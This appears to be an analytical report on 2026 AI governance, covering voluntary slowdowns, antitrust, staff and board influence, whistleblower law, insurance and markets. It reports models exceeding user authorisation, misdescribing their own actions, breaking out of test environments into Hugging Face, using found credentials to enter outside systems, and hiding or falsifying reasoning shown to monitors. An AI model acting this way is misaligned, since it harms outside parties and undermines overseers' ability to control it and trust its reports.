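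China is a more serious obstacle. Amodei accepted that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese ones allows. If they slowed down more, he wrote, unrestrained projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. A purely American agreement could therefore delay development less if that lead were smaller.

### Did anyone slow down?

The best evidence that a developer has kept to its own safety limits is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, a sensitive subject after the Hugging Face breach.

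*OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the model had got worse on two important tests. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, using outside tools or services even where this could be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Yicai had reported a day earlier that OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced model.

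These decisions show that a developer can enforce a limit on itself while competing. OpenAI had a finished model, a launch date and a close competitor, but it held the model back because of its own tests. It had no binding agreement with its rivals, and no law required the delay.

But OpenAI probably sacrificed little. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company still had a very strong product. By early December the public could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap was about two months at most. The faults also mattered commercially, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. And OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of caution was especially useful. A harder test would be whether a developer holds back a model that customers love and that endangers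 only other people.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing for customers in the meantime. On 23 September, Yicai reported that the two companies had cut prices by up to 50 per cent and launched new models on the same day. Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI announced its delay. 吕 reports that it generated text at least 30 per cent faster than its predecessor at the same price. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, so this release didn't necessarily advance the frontier, and Anthropic gave it cybersecurity safeguards previously reserved for stronger models. Amodei had never proposed to stop releasing products.

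Anthropic kept its unconditional promise. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. There was less progress on the mutual promise. The White House Accord, signed at the end of September, contains no limit on the pace of development.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes the mutual promise risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Companies can usually defend a shared technical standard on this basis. An agreement to improve their products more slowly is much harder to defend, because customers lose improvements that competition would have given them.

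A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from accepting any loss of competition for the sake of safety.

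Four consumers filed the first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies the alleged victims as paid subscribers.

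The plaintiffs also cite the companies' own statements as proof that they knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

An obvious weakness of the case is that several executives saying the industry should slow down doesn't show that their companies agreed to do it, and the launches and price cuts later that month look like competition. But the lawsuit could discourage safety agreements even if it fails, because lawyers will now advise executives to say less. It also threatens conditional promises, because if a public essay can count as an offer, a plaintiff might say the same of a published policy that commits a company to hold back when its competitors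 do.

A company doesn't break antitrust law by slowing down on its own or by giving evaluators access. The legal risk begins when competitors agree with each other to slow down, even though that agreement would let them avoid the game's bad outcome.

AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI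 Frontier*.

The suspicion has some basis, since industries have often used safety as a cover for restricting competition. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption. Many would accept something smaller, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific proposal. Such a letter could protect an agreement on testing or sharing information about incidents, but it is less likely to cover the joint speed limit that the second step of Amodei's plan requires.

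One of those experts rejected an exemption for a different reason. The expert argued that the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't lead them to prevent the risks, and that the government should regulate them in advance. A statute avoids the antitrust problem because each company obeys the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. It can also set a penalty that makes holding back the better choice whatever a rival does.

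Amodei moved in the same direction in November. His second essay still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

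## Can employees and boards hold a developer back?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but it doesn't stop a company's own staff and directors from slowing it down. Staff and directors also learn about a dangerous model sooner than any regulator. Staff at frontier developers have changed a few decisions, mostly when hundreds of them acted together or when outsiders were already watching. Boards have greater formal powers but have rarely been seen to use them against management. OpenAI's board clearly did so in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days.

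### Why staff have bargaining power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and much of what they know comes from experience and isn't written down. When a senior researcher leaves, the developer may lose months of progress to a rival. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so employees can credibly threaten to leave.

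| What staff can do | Why it may work | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn managers or the board | The people who can fix the problem hear about it early and in detail | Leaders can ignore the warning without outsiders knowing, or dismiss the employee |
| Refuse to do the work | The project stalls if few others can do it | Colleagues or a rival company take over |
| Sign a public letter | A company can't easily punish hundreds of people | The letter commits the company to nothing |
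| Resign in public | People tend to believe someone who gives up a large salary | The company hires a replacement, and confidentiality terms limit what the person can reveal |
| Tell a regulator | Officials may be able to investigate or impose a fine | The conduct may be legal, and the employee may fear a lawsuit |

Pay in shares discourages employees from quitting or speaking out. Employees usually receive their shares over several years, so anyone who quits early gives up the rest. Those who stay can also lose money by speaking out. If an engineer holds $5 million in shares and a public warning cuts the company's value by 4 per cent, the engineer loses $200,000 even if the company does not retaliate.

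Employee protest has held a developer back at least once. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

Staff may also become easier to replace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI. If the plan succeeds, a researcher's refusal to work will delay a project much less than it does now.

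### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, so its investors had no vote on his dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

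This is the clearest case of how much power AI staff have when they act together, and they used it to defeat the board meant to supervise their chief executive. Share grants and rival employers usually weaken dissenters, but here they helped the revolt. Employees expected to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft's job offer meant they could leave together without losing their careers.

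The board had told the staff very little about its reasons for dismissing Altman, and many of them were loyal to him, so we can't conclude that they chose profit over safety. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. But any board that considers removing a chief executive over safety now knows that it needs the staff's support, because otherwise nearly all of them may leave.

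### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also prohibited them from revealing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

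Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and within a week it released most former employees from the promise. Publicity clearly changed this decision. The decision was also easy to change, because the clause had nothing to do with any product, and keeping it would have alarmed every current employee and recruit who expected to be paid in shares.

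The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to abandon such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

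### Warnings that OpenAI ignored, and one that it heeded

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published its account on 29 September, and Business Standard reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

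The emails make this stronger evidence than most accounts by unhappy staff. Better monitoring might have revealed the break-in sooner, but the emails don't prove that it would have prevented it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

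Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that staff raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent board members a memo about weak security and lost his job in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason, while OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, not for raising concerns.

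Yet on 28 September 2026, the day before the Times published its report, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns the company's researchers raised. This is the best recent example of internal pressure delaying a release.

Since the two employees sent their emails, the Hugging Face breach had embarrassed the company around the world, and Altman had publicly endorsed a slowdown. The researchers also had test results for a particular model, whereas the two employees had asked for better monitoring in general. It is impossible to say which difference mattered most, but ignoring the researchers in September would have been much riskier for OpenAI's leaders than ignoring the emails had been.

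### Letters and resignations in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause some training, partly in response to such concerns. Both companies were also investigating their models' unauthorised actions, so they might have paused anyway. The effect was limited, because on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

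Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

Researchers had given similar warnings when leaving AI companies before, but this time two people who still led teams at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers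 keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

Coxon certainly informed the public. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew when the chief executives called for a slowdown. Coxon may not have prompted those calls. Amodei published his essay within a week of the resignation, but he gave other reasons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had apparently been discussing safety together for several weeks by then. There is no good evidence that the resignation itself changed what Anthropic trained or released.

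### Would it help to keep the strongest models inside?

By November the argument had moved from how to release the next models to whether to release them at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

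These sources are anonymous and not a representative sample, so "many" could mean a majority or a worried minority. They are more specific about their technical concerns, saying that some advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which undermines one of the main ways of catching bad behaviour.

Under one proposal, companies would use their most powerful models only internally and sell products built with their help, which would keep the models away from criminals. This would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model did most of the damage. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow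 its releases. Neither company said whether staff pressure was the reason.

Employees would also become more important as witnesses if a developer kept its best model for internal use. Customers and outside researchers can't find faults in a model they never see, and the EU's AI Act might not apply to it. The developer's staff might be the only people who knew that something had gone wrong.

### What boards and trusts can block

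OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that are supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. The White House Accord now requires all six companies that signed it to have a board committee on safety.

| Body | What it can do | Publicly known use against management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's profit-making company | The non-profit's board removed Altman in 2023, but he returned |
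| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Demand safeguards or halt a release | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | None, though it has chosen directors |

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company since a restructuring in October 2025. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so it is not a very independent check. The safety committee has more direct power, because it can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee never needed the power, used it quietly or was reluctant to use it. The Associated Press credits researchers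 with the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and does not mention the committee.

Anthropic's trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. They now choose four of seven. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their special shares carry no general vote on matters other than choosing directors. The trust can mostly stop company decisions only indirectly, by replacing directors, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes it simply as able to stop them. The company's safety policy also gives the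 trustees some powers of approval, but Anthropic can rewrite that policy.

Even the trust's board majority is less secure than it looks. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three at that time, he would have had the deciding vote.

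The rules changed again for the stock market listing in November. The seven founders now hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect three directors. The trust fills the other four seats, but it doesn't fully control one of them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that when the trust appoints the director for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. If the founders' three directors opposed the trust's other three, Anthropic's staff could therefore decide who controls the board.

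This gives employees a formal power that OpenAI's employees never had. Whether it favours caution depends on the employees. Those who share Hubinger's fears might support a trust that wanted to stop a model, but most also own shares, and OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive in 2023. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust's current choices of director fit that description. The three in place in October were a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

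Older doubts about the trust concern who can abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's charter contains no such override, but loops suspects that there is one in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This makes it harder for investors to sue over a costly safety decision. But it does not force directors to make such a decision, because only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue them for failing to balance these interests.

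### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter. Since January 2026, frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer's conduct is legal. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, and overrides contracts that would prevent either kind of report. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Executives would find it harder to hide a complaint like the one from OpenAI's two employees if it came through that channel.

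SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general law. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists. An employee who foresaw something like the Hugging Face breach might also struggle to show that it would meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic harm, though the law could still protect a report about poor monitoring if that monitoring violated the company's published safety framework.

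European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It also lets them go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act. But most frontier research staff work in the United States or Britain, where European courts can do little to protect their jobs.

Anthropic's listing gave its employees another protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which prohibits listed American companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The Act now covers a researcher who reports a belief that Anthropic is misleading investors about the safety of its models, but it does not cover reports of a danger that the company has honestly disclosed.

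All these laws reduce what an employee risks by speaking, but they don't require anyone to act on the information. California's attorney general can seek a fine if an employee reports that a developer broke its own safety framework. But if the employee reports a model that is dangerous and complies with the framework, SB 53 protects the employee, but the state can't stop the model.

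## Do customers, investors and insurers pay for safety?

Customers, investors and insurers influence a developer through its revenue, its cost of raising money and its insurance premiums. They have good reason to pay for a model that is safe for them to use, but there is little evidence that they pay to protect anyone else. In 2026 one very large customer, the US Department of Defense, punished a developer for trying to protect other people.

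### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

A law firm whose AI assistant invents a court case will probably find out, and it knows which product to blame. The firm can cancel its subscription or demand a better contract, and a shop whose chatbot leaks customers' addresses can do the same. A developer that prevents such failures can charge more and keep its customers longer, so its competitors have to match it.

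Outsiders have much less leverage. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attacker used, and it has no subscription to cancel. The developer's customer is the attacker, who would rather have fewer safeguards. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless developer can go for years without one and look as safe as a careful one.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a milder case that Anthropic described in its share prospectus. During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of organisations that were not party to the tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

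### A safeguard worth buying that nobody buys

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. Suppose also that the developer can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, and that courts would hold it liable only half the time, perhaps because victims often can't prove which model was involved. The developer's expected cost is then 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year.

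A safeguard that removes the risk costs $40 million a year. Buying it would leave society $60 million better off but the developer $35 million worse off, so a developer that cares only about money wouldn't buy it.

| Situation | Developer's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, liable half the time | $5 million | No |
| Can pay $10 billion, always liable | $10 million | No |
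| Can pay $100 billion, liable half the time | $50 million | Yes |
| Can pay $100 billion, always liable | $100 million | Yes |

Better courts alone don't solve the problem, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Some frontier developers are now much richer than the one in the example. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, though it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would buy the safeguard if courts held it liable at least 40 per cent of the time. But even Anthropic couldn't cover the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

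Customers sometimes pay for safety unintentionally, when a safeguard also improves the product. If the safeguard also made the model more reliable, and buyers paid an extra $36 million a year for that, the developer in the first row would gain $41 million by spending $40 million. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, since the model's faults would have bothered customers too. Markets are much less likely to produce safeguards that protect only outsiders or that make the product worse for the buyer. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 makes the product worse because it also rejects harmless programming requests, and Anthropic built it under government pressure.

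### Do business buyers choose the safer developer?

Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-conscious choice to win business customers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses*. Its revenue rose 1,088 per cent in 2025, to $4.6 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August 2026. Nolan links the sudden growth in users to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The revenue figures are therefore consistent with customers paying for safety, but also with customers choosing Claude Code because it writes good software.

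The third quarter of 2026 is a slightly better test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so Anthropic should have gained ground if business buyers avoided developers whose models harm outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks it lost ground that quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent over three months, to $16.8 billion, which he considers disappointing by the company's own standards. The causes he gives are all things a buyer notices directly: several models that users disliked, the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and problems with how Fable retains customers' data.

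This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, and large companies rarely change suppliers within weeks. At least one other developer also admitted to break-ins that summer, so a buyer who cared about them had no obvious alternative with a clean record. Still, the Hugging Face breach doesn't appear to have led many customers to switch to OpenAI's closest competitor.

Large buyers could demand more safety than they do. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract. If either of those two had insisted on outside safety testing, Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse. But a buyer can use the same leverage to demand fewer restrictions.

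### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two then disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

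In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems. By late October Anthropic had asked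 the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. That fear helps explain why a customer might punish a supplier for limits that protect outsiders. The limits mainly protect people whom the military might watch or target, who are not party to the contract. A military buyer sees these limits as a reliability problem, because the software might refuse an order.

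The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that elected governments and courts, not suppliers, should decide how the military may use a lawful product. But it could have acted on that principle by buying from someone else. The designation went further and restricted what other companies could buy, which an ordinary customer can't do, so the dispute involves state power as well as market pressure.

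Losing the contract was a small direct loss for Anthropic, since its full value was about 4 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue and about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect losses could be larger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the public version of its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The penalty did not make Amodei give up the limits, but other developers can now see what such limits may cost them.

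### What investors did with a warning about extinction

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, about a month after a version leaked to the press. Warnings to investors fill some 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It also admitted that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures as it competes to build the best models.

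Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list of risks doesn't prove that managers expect the worst. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic probably didn't expect investors to reward expensive caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also listed its safety stance as a business risk, because the stance might provoke "political backlash" or unusually harsh regulation.

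Investors bought the shares anyway. According to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, Anthropic had suggested a price of $70 to $78 but charged $83. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November. The offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX's in June.

The price soon fell. By 24 November the shares had dropped below $76, which was 8.5 per cent under the offer price, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for that day's decline. Other AI shares had been falling too. It would be tempting to conclude that investors had finally taken fright at the technology, but contemporary reports give financial and political reasons:

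- *Returns and valuation.* Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off soon enough, and whether Anthropic could justify a valuation of about 40 times its sales over the past year.
- *Debt and politics.* Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to the borrowing behind new data centres, the election of lawmakers who oppose them and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive.

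Anthropic had reportedly hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion but ended its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion. Fear of accidents may explain part of the difference, though no one can say how much, and nothing in these accounts supports attributing the fall to safety concerns.

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the risk of human extinction in an offering document. Investors have little reason to price that risk into a single company's shares. Someone who sells Anthropic and buys a supermarket chain is no safer, since extinction would wipe out both investments. A $100 billion accident, however, could ruin the developer and leave the supermarket chain in business. Shareholders should care about that, but only up to the value of their shares, because limited liability protects the rest of their wealth.

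Share prices after accidents would be more direct evidence. In British finance, Armour and colleagues found that a firm's share price did not react when the victims were outsiders. We can't run the same test on the two leading AI developers for the summer of 2026, because OpenAI was private and Anthropic did not list until November. Google and Meta are listed, but they earn most of their money from other businesses, so an AI incident would be hard to detect in their share prices.

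Anthropic's payment commitments to its suppliers may affect its safety decisions more than its share price does. According to the leaked prospectus, it has $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills notes that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other contracts. If Anthropic holds back a model to fix a fault, it loses revenue but must still make those minimum payments.

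### Did OpenAI delay its share offering for safety?

On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he cited the work needed on safety and alignment, and said he was happy to do that work as a private company. If safety was the real reason, OpenAI put off raising a great deal of money for it.

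But OpenAI had been considering a delay since June. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) attributes this to unstable technology shares, and *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) adds that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Altman's statement three weeks later ruled out only a listing before 2027.

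Investors then became harder to persuade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that in September OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because interest was lower than expected. Safety may have made the delay easier to accept, but the financial reasons came first and would probably have been enough to cause it.

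Altman's remark about staying private still suggests that he expected public shareholders would make careful work harder. Critics of Anthropic's listing have the same worry.

### How insurance could make developers careful

An insurer can charge careless developers more, insist on particular safeguards or refuse to cover some losses. It has a reason to do this well, because it loses money when it misjudges a risk.

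In the example above, voluntary insurance would not help. A developer with $10 billion to lose has no reason to buy cover beyond that amount. The premium would be $5 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The $40 million safeguard would save the developer at most $5 million, so it still wouldn't buy the safeguard. If the government required cover for the full $100 billion, the premium would be $50 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, and the developer would gain $10 million a year by installing it.

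This works only if the insurer can check the safeguard and estimate the risk, and there is very little history from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the insurer can't tell whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the right premium for the full cover could be anything from $5 million to $500 million. It is also unclear whether anyone would sell so much cover. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

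Even ordinary AI failures are hard to insure, because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 policyholders each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer will usually face about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If they all depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, the average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100.

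### Exclusions, new cover and the AIUC-1 certificate

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and through policies that cover professional mistakes. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. Without a total for comparison, that count doesn't show what share of the market the exclusions affect.

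Other policies don't mention AI at all. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) reports that a think tank found the market split, with no clear standard, and warned that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to cause disputes too.

In principle, an exclusion gives a business a reason to demand a safer product from its AI supplier, because the business has to bear its own AI losses. But Lucas reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies, and a company that doesn't know it has lost its cover won't change what it buys. The exclusions also mostly affect businesses that use AI, so any pressure reaches frontier developers only indirectly.

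Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies insurers with evidence on AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in the problem. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), she also claims that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cyber insurance security checklists for AI.

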